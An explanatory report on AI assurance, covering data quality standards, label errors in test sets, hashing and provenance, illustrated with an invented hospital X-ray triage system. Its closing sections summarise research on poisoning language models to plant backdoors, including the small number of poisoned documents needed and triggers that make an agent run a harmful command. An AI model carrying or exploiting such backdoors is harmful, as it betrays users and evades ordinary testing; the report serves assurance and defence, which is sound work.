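# Data integrity, robust decisions and risk models in AI assurance

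## What AI assurance is and what it must show

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system is trustworthy for a stated use, and communicating the result to the people who will rely on the system. Those people can seldom check for themselves. For example, neither a hospital manager who buys software nor the patient can inspect it to see whether it works. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines the term similarly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

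A trustworthy system deserves trust, whether or not anybody trusts it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, based its plan for the field, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), on this difference. The plan says that people who trust a bad system run risks they have not noticed, and people who distrust a good one miss its benefits. The stated use matters as much, since software that sorts adults' X-rays well may be useless on a children's ward. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, argues that a reviewer needs to ask not only whether a system is safe but also which claim someone is making, within what system boundary, against which kind of risk, and on what evidence.

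*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a level of assurance as the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Where the practice came from

AI assurance grew out of two fields, of which safety engineering is the older. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces safety engineering back nearly 4,000 years to the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. Steam engines and railways brought new dangers and new procedures, such as signalling rules to keep two trains off the same track. Structured methods of risk analysis spread after the Second World War, which the standards body BSI attributes largely to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to worries about nuclear power. For critical computer-based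 systems, engineers now typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low, so they also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its dangers are and how those dangers are controlled. They set out the justification in an assurance case, a structured argument linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case.

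Machine learning is hard to fit into this tradition because a model's inner workings result from training rather than piece-by-piece design. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible for now to understand a model as well as the tradition requires. They prefer to put simpler, well-understood guards around the AI rather than vouch for the AI itself, though they concede that this is hard when the guard must also perceive the world, as in a self-driving car.

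The other tradition behind AI assurance is accountancy, in which an independent person examines a company's figures so that outsiders can rely on them. In 2020, the UK government began to study how this might apply to AI. Its *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) noted that people were using "audit" both for checking an organisation's compliance and for feeding a system inputs to see whether it discriminates. The CDEI roadmap, published that December, borrowed the accountants' template for an assurance engagement. Such an engagement has three parties (whoever is responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the findings), an agreed subject, criteria to judge it by, enough relevant and reliable evidence, and a conclusion. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) draws on both traditions and adds that evidence about a continually changing AI system goes out of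 date and needs renewing.

### An invented hospital

As an invented example, a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and has too few radiologists to read them as they arrive. It installs software that gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung. X-rays that score above a cut-off go to the top of the reading list. The rest wait in order of arrival, sometimes until the next day. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so the software affects only the reading order.

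In this invented example, the developers trained their model on 100,000 of the hospital's old X-rays, using labels that another program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. They then tested it on 5,000 X-rays they had set aside. When the model scored a random pair of X-rays, one urgent and one non-urgent, it scored the urgent one higher 94% of the time. This is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

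Suppose the vendor claims that, at this hospital, the software will put at least 90 of every 100 X-rays that show a collapsed lung at the top of the list. The evidence is a separate test on 400 such X-rays from last year, of which the software put 388 at the top. The argument connects that result to the claim. It assumes that next year's patients will resemble last year's, that radiologists confirmed the collapsed lungs by looking at the images, that none of the 400 X-rays was among the training images, and that the hospital is installing the same version that the vendor tested. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the test result is accurate. If the hospital replaces its scanner in March, the test result doesn't change, but the argument is no longer complete because the new scanner's images may differ from those tested.

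That gap between evidence and claim also separates assurance from testing. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with a preset measure. It yields evidence, often the best available, but somebody still has to show that the test bears on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that has made AI systems more reliable, but they don't consider it assurance, which they say requires a rationally justified claim that failures will stay below some bound.

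The line between assurance and auditing is less clear. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws it by analogy with accounting. In the paper's terms, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process that led to those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life, and aims at improvement. Auditing is therefore one large part of assurance. An auditor at the invented hospital might check six months of reading lists for urgent cases left at the bottom. An assurance team would also have asked, before anyone switched the software on, who chose the cut-off and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this, so the difference is partly one of terminology.

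Certification is narrower than assurance. An independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met a set standard. A certificate can be one product of assurance, and its value to the invented hospital depends on how relevant the standard is to that hospital's patients.

Risk management is wider than assurance. It covers deciding which risks to accept, what to do about the others, and where to set the risk threshold above which a system may not run or needs further safeguards. Having a nurse look through the low-priority list every two hours would be risk management, while showing that the nurse catches what the software misses would be assurance.

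### What a good average score leaves open

The invented score of 0.94 is respectable, but it does not show whether the data behind it were sound, whether the decisions will stay reliable when the scanner or the patients change, or what happens to a patient when the system is wrong. Research on real chest X-ray models gives reason to worry about all three.

When some test labels are wrong, part of a model's score comes from reproducing the errors. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two large public datasets that software had labelled from written reports. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. For pneumonia labels in CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. In one case the software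 recorded pneumonia although the written report stated that nothing suggested it. The sample had equal numbers of each finding, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole datasets. In CheXpert, however, the original reports supported the radiologists over the labels in 64 of 70 disputed cases.

A model can miss far more cases of a condition at a new hospital even when its average score barely changes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one model's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs), the share of true cases it flagged, fell from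 0.424 to 0.008, or about one case in 121. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of sick and healthy patients all fall at the new hospital, their order can stay the same while almost nobody scores above the old cut-off. Sensitivity rose for some other findings. Patients, camera views and labelling methods all differed between the sites, so the study cannot isolate a cause, but it supports resetting the cut-offs on a local sample before use.

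Researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. A shift does not always change a model's errors in the same direction. When Rafferty and Rajan applied cut-offs from one dataset to another, most models flagged nearly every case. One reached a sensitivity of 0.999 with a specificity (the share of healthy cases left unflagged) of 0.001, so its flags would barely help a hospital decide which cases to read first. Ranking also got worse. One of Rafferty and Rajan's models scored 0.921 on its home dataset, which Chapagai and colleagues also used for training, but only 0.516 on CheXpert images, where Chapagai and colleagues had found 0.824. The two teams used different labels, findings and training methods, and the gap between their CheXpert results has no single obvious explanation.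 A hospital therefore has to measure how much performance it will lose, because it cannot look this up in the literature.

A model's performance can also differ between groups of patients at the same hospital. Within the CheXpert dataset, one of Rafferty and Rajan's models had an AUROC of 0.883 for people aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40.

An average score gives every mistake the same weight, even though some harm patients more than others. A missed pneumonia can delay lifesaving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. For triage, *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) prioritizes avoiding missed abnormalities. How much harm a miss does at the hypothetical hospital depends on facts that are not in any test set, such as how long the queue is at night and whether an emergency doctor has already looked at the image.

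### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers describe that last problem in terms of harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury or damage. In ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, it includes damage to property and the environment and, in the current edition, the loss of medical information through a security breach, according to the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021). A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the ocean as an example. Crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They add that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

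The hazard of software that only supplies information needs careful definition, because a wrong score on a screen doesn't directly injure anyone. The consultancy Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* treats incorrect information as a link in a chain of causes. It suggests that one workable definition of a hazard is a device's outward behaviour that contributes to harm. At the invented hospital, that behaviour is placing an urgent X-ray low on the list, and the harm is what late treatment does to the patient. Somebody might still intervene at several steps between the two.

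Kaplan and Garrick define risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, a scenario *s* with its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, produces a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level. A risk model describes the steps from hazard to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity, and so provides the contents of the triplets.

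Many engineers simplify risk to probability multiplied by consequence. Bloomfield and Rushby say risk is generally understood this way, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, presents the product as an often-used definition. Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. At the invented hospital, for example, a one-in-two chance of waiting an extra 20 minutes and a 1-in-144 chance of waiting an extra day both average out at ten minutes, but a patient with a collapsed lung would not consider them equal. This problem matters little when severity is fixed and only frequency varies, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby use the product. ISO 14971 describes risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is the safer default because it keeps the two numbers separate until someone has a reason to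 combine them.

A list of scenarios may also omit the dangerous one, as critics said of a famous American study of nuclear reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a scenario called "other" and asking what probability it deserves, given that nothing of the kind has happened yet. They could do this because they treated probability as a degree of belief and used "frequency" only for what can be counted in repeated trials. For a new AI system, "other" may have the highest probability in the table, and there is little evidence for estimating it.

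### Four properties that come apart

Data quality is how well data suit a stated purpose, for example how complete, accurate and representative they are. ISO/IEC (2008) list fifteen such characteristics in their standard data quality model and note that stakeholders will rank them differently. Data integrity means that data have not been altered, lost or corrupted without authority. Official definitions vary slightly. Of the four in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *data integrity*, three cover only unauthorised alteration and one also covers accidental change or loss.

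Robustness and reliability are properties of the system. Robustness is the degree to which its decisions stay correct when inputs or operating conditions change, and reliability is how dependably it performs its task in its actual conditions of use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes similar definitions from an international standard, which defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

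Data can have integrity but poor quality. At the invented hospital, every label in the archive might be exactly as the labelling program wrote it, with a complete record of its origin and handling (its provenance), and a third of the pneumonia labels might still be wrong. According to a note to an industrial security standard, reproduced in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon entry *Data Integrity*, integrity concerns the constancy of data values, not what they represent. If a well-meaning technician corrected the labels one night without permission or any log, the data's quality would improve but its integrity would be lost.

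A system can also be reliable without being robust, or robust without being reliable. Software that scores X-rays correctly every day for three years on one scanner, then goes wrong the week the hospital buys a different one, was reliable but not robust. If its scores hold steady across scanners and patients, the software is robust, but it is still unreliable if its server crashes every Monday and leaves a morning's X-rays unscored.

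Sound data do not guarantee either property. A model trained on correct, untampered labels might still learn that a marker printed by the emergency department's portable machine usually means an urgent case, and fail when the marker changes. Conversely, a model trained on flawed labels can perform well on new data. The models that Chapagai and colleagues trained on noisy, report-derived labels ranked cases better in Hanoi than on their own test data, with one average AUROC rising from 0.829 to 0.893. The researchers found this consistent with the Hanoi labels being cleaner, since five radiologists had agreed on them. If that explanation is right, the original test data had understated the models' performance.

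## Measuring whether data are fit for their purpose

Data quality depends on what the data are used for. The invented hospital's archive of old X-rays may have served well as a medical record for years and still be a poor basis for testing software that sorts a reading list. The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for machine learning, starts from this problem. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that older standards dealt with the purposes of the people who produced the data, because those people used to be the main users. Machine learning teams mostly work with data that others produced for other reasons.

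Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), provides measures for 23 characteristics. Some of them, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, apply to a whole dataset rather than a single entry. Part 3 covers management. Part 4 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets out a process that runs from data requirements to decommissioning and includes checks on labels. Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) assigns responsibilities to governing bodies, managers and data owners. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) relates the series to the data rules in the EU AI Act. The organisation still has to choose its own pass levels, because ISO/IEC tie acceptance criteria to the particular use.

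### An assessment at the invented hospital

An assessment starts with a statement of what the data will be used for, which ISO/IEC call the data usage scope. At the invented hospital, the data might be used to test software that sorts the reading list for adult chest X-rays from two fixed machines and one portable machine.

The team then bases its requirements for the data on what they have to support, which here is the vendor's claim that 90 out of every 100 collapsed lungs go to the top of the list. The test data must include enough collapsed lungs to check that figure, images from all three machines, and labels from radiologists who looked at the images. None of the patients can also appear in the training data. Missing billing codes don't matter, because the claim doesn't depend on them.

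Each requirement needs a measure and a pass level. For the labels, the measure could be the share that match the joint verdict of two radiologists, and the pass level 99%. It is best to set the level before measuring, because 97% can look acceptable once it is the result. The level can be lower for training data than for test data, because a model can often learn well despite some wrong labels, while a wrong test label directly distorts the test result. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom also described different acceptance thresholds for training and validation data.

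If the radiologists have time to re-read 300 of the 5,000 test X-rays, the team should draw those 300 at random. Picking the most suspicious labels would help find errors, but it would bias the estimate of how common they are. If the radiologists find nine wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and the data fail. If they find none, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

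ISO/IEC's data quality report contains the requirements, the measures, the results and a judgement on whether the data pass. The hospital should also record what it could not measure. For example, if ambulances take patients with the worst chest injuries to a trauma centre across the city, the hospital's archive has no X-rays of such injuries, and nobody knows how the software would score one if a patient came in without an ambulance.

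### Representative data can miss the important cases

A dataset is representative if its mix of cases resembles the population of interest, and it has good coverage if it contains enough examples of each situation that matters. These two goals can conflict when the important cases are rare.

The invented hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, or 73,000 a year. If 400 of those show a collapsed lung, a representative test set of 5,000 will contain about 27. Even if the software finds all 27, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/27), or 89.5%, which is just short of the vendor's 90%. This is a good reason to collect all 400. But the enlarged set will have a higher proportion of collapsed lungs than a normal day, so somebody has to weight the results to match real use before quoting an overall failure rate.

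Collecting more data in the same way does not fill every gap. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes in vehicle fleets destroy the recording hardware, so the team never receives the data. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which the product owner said account for 95% of fatal accidents. Those are one person's round numbers, but the reason the data are missing is clear enough.

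Artificial data can help with rare cases, and the same product owner used artificial scenarios for this. Another participant pointed out that artificial examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without covering the boundary between classes any better.

### ETSI's 18 metrics

The European standards body ETSI has tried to turn data quality into formulas. Its *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) covers completeness, accuracy, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, redundancy, precision, reliability, timeliness, availability, coverage, lineage, traceability, label quality, measurement bias, representation bias, anonymity and confidentiality. Some of these metrics overlap. For example, uniqueness is 100% minus redundancy, and lineage and traceability both count the critical data elements with a documented history.

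For a dataset with *N* records and *M* required attributes, completeness is the share of required values that are present:

*C* = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *Iᵢⱼ*) / (*N* × *M*)

Here *Iᵢⱼ* is 1 if record *i* has a value for attribute *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. ETSI's example is a log of five records from an industrial pump, each with five required values. Three of the 25 values are missing, so completeness is 22/25, or 88%. But the missing values are in three different records, so software that rejects incomplete records would discard three of the five, or 60% of the log.

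Label quality is the number of labels that match an expert-checked "gold standard", divided by the number assessed. In ETSI's example, seven of ten labels on objects in road scenes pass. Two of the failures name the wrong kind of vehicle. The third correctly names a pedestrian, but its box overlaps the correct box by 0.88, below the required 0.9. A slightly lower threshold would have raised the score from 70% to 80%.

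The integrity score is a plain average:

Integrity = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3

ETSI apply it to ten customer records, including a customer aged 150 and a purchase date that reads "invalid-date", and get 91%.

ETSI then tried the metrics on two public datasets. The first, NASA's simulation of 100 jet engines running until they fail, has 20,631 rows and 26 columns. ETSI found no missing values, no duplicate rows and no breaks in the time sequence, and scored the data 100% for integrity.

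The second dataset has records on 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and researchers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It was 99.1% complete, with 4,262 of 455,854 values missing. The file marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that looked only for blanks would have reported the data as 100% complete. When ETSI grouped people by age, race, sex and country, at least one group contained only one person, so anybody who knew those four facts about that person could find their record.

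In the census data, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. ETSI call this ratio "representation bias" and treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias, but it does not measure how well the data represent women. Women make up a third of the records, and if they made up half, with the same share of high earners, the ratio would still be 0.36. The ratio may accurately reflect American pay in 1994. In that case the data could suit a historian of wages, but a bank that trained lending software on them might repeat the pattern.

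### What a perfect score proves

ETSI's accuracy score for the engines comes from 192 readings of one temperature sensor on one engine. The readings averaged 642.45, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5. ETSI accepted any reading within three standard deviations of the average, from 640.95 to 643.95, and all of them passed.

These limits are calculated from the same readings they test. If the sensor always read 20 degrees too high, the average and both limits would also rise by 20, and every reading would still pass. Even random digits would score at least 89%, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most one ninth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations from their average. ETSI also mentions a range of 640 to 645 based on knowledge of the engine. This is a better check because it doesn't depend on the readings, although readings one degree too high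 would still pass.

ETSI are also inconsistent about the unit, giving the range in degrees Celsius in two places and in degrees Rankine, an American engineering scale, in a third. On the Rankine scale, 642 degrees is about 84 °C. Rankine is very probably right, because the fan-inlet temperature in the same file, 518.67, then converts to exactly 15 °C, the standard sea-level value in aviation. The engine data scored only 75% on ETSI's traceability metric because their documentation leaves some units unclear, but they still scored 100% for integrity.

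Several other high scores rest on similarly narrow checks.

| Score | What ETSI checked | What would score equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Engine timeliness, 99.4% | 1,000 simulated network delays | Any other file, given the same simulated delays |
| Census label quality, 100% | 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 | A file with wrong labels for any of the other 32,408 people |
| Census coverage, 100% | Whether all five racial categories appear | A file with one person in each category |

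The integrity score can also miss unauthorised changes, which the definition ETSI quote rules out, because the formula doesn't take account of who changed what. If somebody swapped the labels of 50 urgent and 50 non-urgent X-rays at the invented hospital, the score would stay at 100%, because no value would be missing, every label would be permitted, and no record would contradict another. To detect the swap, the hospital would need something trustworthy to compare the labels with.

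An assessor therefore learns more from a low score than from a high one. Simple checks are worth running just because they can expose missing values, duplicates and unprotected personal details. Markovic (2026) reported in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the group behind the metrics has built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18. Diego Lopez, who chairs ETSI's data committee, told Markovic that the metrics give quantitative evidence of whether a dataset is fit for its purpose. ETSI is more cautious in the document itself, conceding that true accuracy is often impossible to calculate for data like the census, because somebody would have to compare the stated incomes with tax records.

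### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong test labels also occur outside chest X-rays. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports them in ten widely used test sets. The researchers used models to flag improbable labels and showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. If fewer than three workers agreed with a label, the researchers counted it as wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or about 6%. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

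The estimate for ImageNet has since doubled. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the same test images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any category. The team traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that the snake was a sidewinder. The annotators had to keep revising the category definitions. In an earlier trial on difficult images, they had accepted an AI model's correction about half the time. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes from now on, but they argue that nobody can realistically label a dataset this large correctly in one pass.

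The new labels raised the accuracy of conventional image models by up to 1.2% and that of language models that can read images by 5–6%. Part of these gains may come from more generous scoring, since a model now gets credit for naming any of several objects in a picture.

The effect can be larger on tests built from images that earlier models got wrong, because this selects mislabeled images as well as hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines one such test, ImageNet-Hard. On the half that comes from ImageNet, the best of 103 models scored 62.5% with the original labels and 70.5% when corrected labels also counted. About half of the model's original errors were on images for which the test accepted no correct answer. Wrong labels also helped the model on other images, as 13% of the answers originally marked correct named something that was not in the picture.

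The corrections changed the models' ranking less than they changed their accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues had also found rankings unaffected at the error rates they measured. On ImageNet, however, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one if the share of wrong labels had been six percentage points higher. These results are reassuring for somebody choosing between two models, but much less helpful in assurance, where the claim is usually about how often one particular system fails.

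Simple arithmetic shows the limit. Let *d* be the share of test items on which the model disagrees with the label, *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and *f* the model's true failure rate on those items. The model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label itself is wrong, so *f* cannot exceed *d* + *e*. By similar reasoning it cannot be less than the difference between them:

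|*d* − *e*| ≤ *f* ≤ *d* + *e*

If 3% of a test's labels are wrong and a model disagrees with 2% of the labels, its true failure rate on the test is between 1% and 5%. A model that agrees with every label has reproduced all the wrong ones, so its true failure rate is 3%. Without more information about which labels are wrong, no result on this test can establish a failure rate below 3%.

If a tester assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors, the true failure rate for yes-or-no labels is (*d* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). The result is very sensitive to the label error rate, *e*. If the model disagrees with 3.94% of the labels (*d*), the formula gives a failure rate of 1.0% when *e* is 3%, but 1.5% when *e* is 2.5% and 0.5% when *e* is 3.5%. The invented hospital's sample of 300 is too small to distinguish between these values of *e*. The assumption is also doubtful, because a model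 trained on one program's labels may well learn that program's mistakes. It is safer to check and correct the test labels, including some that the model agrees with, because errors shared by the model and the labels would otherwise go unnoticed.

Wrong labels can also keep cases out of a test. The invented vendor's result, 388 out of 400, covers only X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs. Suppose last year's archive held 40 more X-rays of collapsed lungs that nobody had labelled as such. If the software put all 40 at the bottom, the true figure would be 388 out of 440, or 88%, and the vendor's claim would be false.

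Using a model to check labels makes it possible to check more of them, but it has the same blind spot. An engineer in the automotive industry described the practice to Gopinath and colleagues. The engineer's team trains a first model, runs it over all the data, and treats an unusually large error as a sign that the annotation is wrong. This finds mistakes in more data than people could review. But the model learned from annotations of the same kind, and if it has learned to treat a mistake as normal, it won't flag that mistake, which then goes back into training.

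### Keeping the evidence up to date

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that data quality in AI is no longer just a property of a stored dataset. They propose "lifecycle assurance", in which every dataset, label or other data artefact comes with evidence for the claim it supports, from training to operation.

Their interviews, held between April and June 2026, suggest why a single check at the start is not enough. A flaw in the training data can reappear in the model's behaviour. One participant described driving software that had picked up a directional bias from an uneven mix of regions in its training data. When a vehicle controlled by a single large model does something wrong, engineers often cannot tell whether the cause was the camera image, the training data or the model itself. Teams could vouch for their own source or check, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so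 a defect could pass through several stages that each looked fine.

Systems also create new data while they run, so inspecting the original datasets will not find every fault. One participant's coding agent, for example, began to respond strangely after its stored memory became corrupted, and recovered only when somebody cleared the memory and reloaded the code.

The study shows that these problems occur, but not how often. Nine of the 16 participants worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI, some were recruited through personal referrals, and only three discussed agent memory in depth. The researchers have not yet tested whether lifecycle assurance improves anything in practice.

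Still, the idea has a modest practical use at the hypothetical hospital. Each finding in its data quality report could include a date, an owner and the conditions under which the finding lapses. For example, when the new scanner arrives in March, the finding about coverage would lapse, but last year's check of the labels would not.

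## Detecting tampering and change in data

The hypothetical hospital could detect swapped labels by comparing its archive with a trusted copy. A cryptographic hash usually takes the place of that copy.

### From the archive to the training run

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel of an image changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In the invented example, an archivist exports the 100,000 X-rays with their labels, hashes every file, and then hashes the list of hashes. This final hash covers the whole dataset, so if anyone swaps labels later, recomputing it will give a different result.

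A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since the archivist hashed them, but the data could already have contained errors such as wrong labels.

Somebody who can change the labels may also be able to replace the stored hash, so people use digital signatures. The archivist has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the hash to make a signature, and the vendor uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. A valid signature shows that someone with the archivist's private key signed exactly these data, but the archivist may not have looked at them, and someone may have stolen the key.

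Data also change for good reasons. The vendor removes patients' names, shrinks the images and corrects 200 labels, and after each step the hash is different. A provenance record explains the differences. Each entry gives the person, the date, what they did, and the hashes before and after. In an append-only ledger, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the one before:

*hₙ* = *H*(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

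Changing an old entry would therefore change every later hash. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the latest hash. With that copy, it can show that nobody has since rewritten the earlier entries, but not that the entries were true. If an employee writes "corrected 200 labels" but introduces 200 errors, the hashes will still match.

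NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends all three tools. If the data fail the check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the database. They define data integrity more broadly than this report does, to include trust in where the data came from.

A trained model is also a file, so hashes can be used to check it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) is a European standard, EN 304 223, on baseline cyber security for AI. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. It requires developers to release hashes for any model components they supply to others. The invented hospital could use these to check that it is installing the version the vendor tested.

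### How little poison is enough

Most language models learn from web pages. Anyone can write some of this text, and there is no approved original whose hash could be used to detect changes. This makes it possible to deliberately place harmful examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them.

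Researchers used to measure this threat as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to supply more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they ran every combination three times.

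The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about as strong. The number of documents also mattered more than their percentage when the team fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on smaller datasets).

The researchers planted only narrow behaviours: gibberish, a switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the safety training that developers normally add before release.

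The number of poisoned documents matters for assurance because a percentage can be falsely reassuring. If a vendor states that 99.999% of its 260 million training documents are clean, that leaves 2,600 that are not, about ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Spot checks help little, because if 250 of the 260 million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would be enough against an attacker who plants 250, but not against one who plants 50,000, because 500 would get through. A more useful claim than a percentage is an upper limit on the number of documents an outsider could have placed in the data.

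The joint guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are only a few, but this is weak protection. An attack using 250 poisoned documents still worked on the 13-billion-parameter models, which had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest models.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden preference, and the attack's strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 was as potent as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters,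 issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times 250, the weaker trigger produced the command on 1.4% of prompts by the same measure, in a single training run. An auditor should ask for both the count and the percentage of poisoned data, and which behaviour they apply to.

Average success rates can also be misleading. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make an image classifier mislabel 100 photographs of aeroplanes. They made eight attempts for each pairing of a photograph with one of nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the pairings succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Photographs that an unpoisoned model had classified correctly throughout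 its training were harder to attack. The team could use this pattern to find vulnerable images without attacking them, although the method failed on a second dataset. Xu and colleagues conclude that averages overstate what attacks can do to the hardest targets. Defenders have to worry about the easiest targets, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those.

### Defences and the evidence for them

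The argument for **source control** is mostly logical, since outsiders can't poison an archive they can't write to. For datasets that consist of links to web pages, the NSA and its partners recommend checking hashes at download, because the content behind a link may have changed since a curator approved it. For text collected by a crawler, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't vet such data not to use it for now. The invented hospital is better placed than a web-scale developer, and should worry more about insiders and stolen passwords.

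**Filtering.** Standard filters are a weak defence because developers designed them to remove low-quality text rather than poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text on public web pages and ran the captured pages through such filters. About 5.5% of the planted text survived, compared with 7.2% of ordinary text in the same places.

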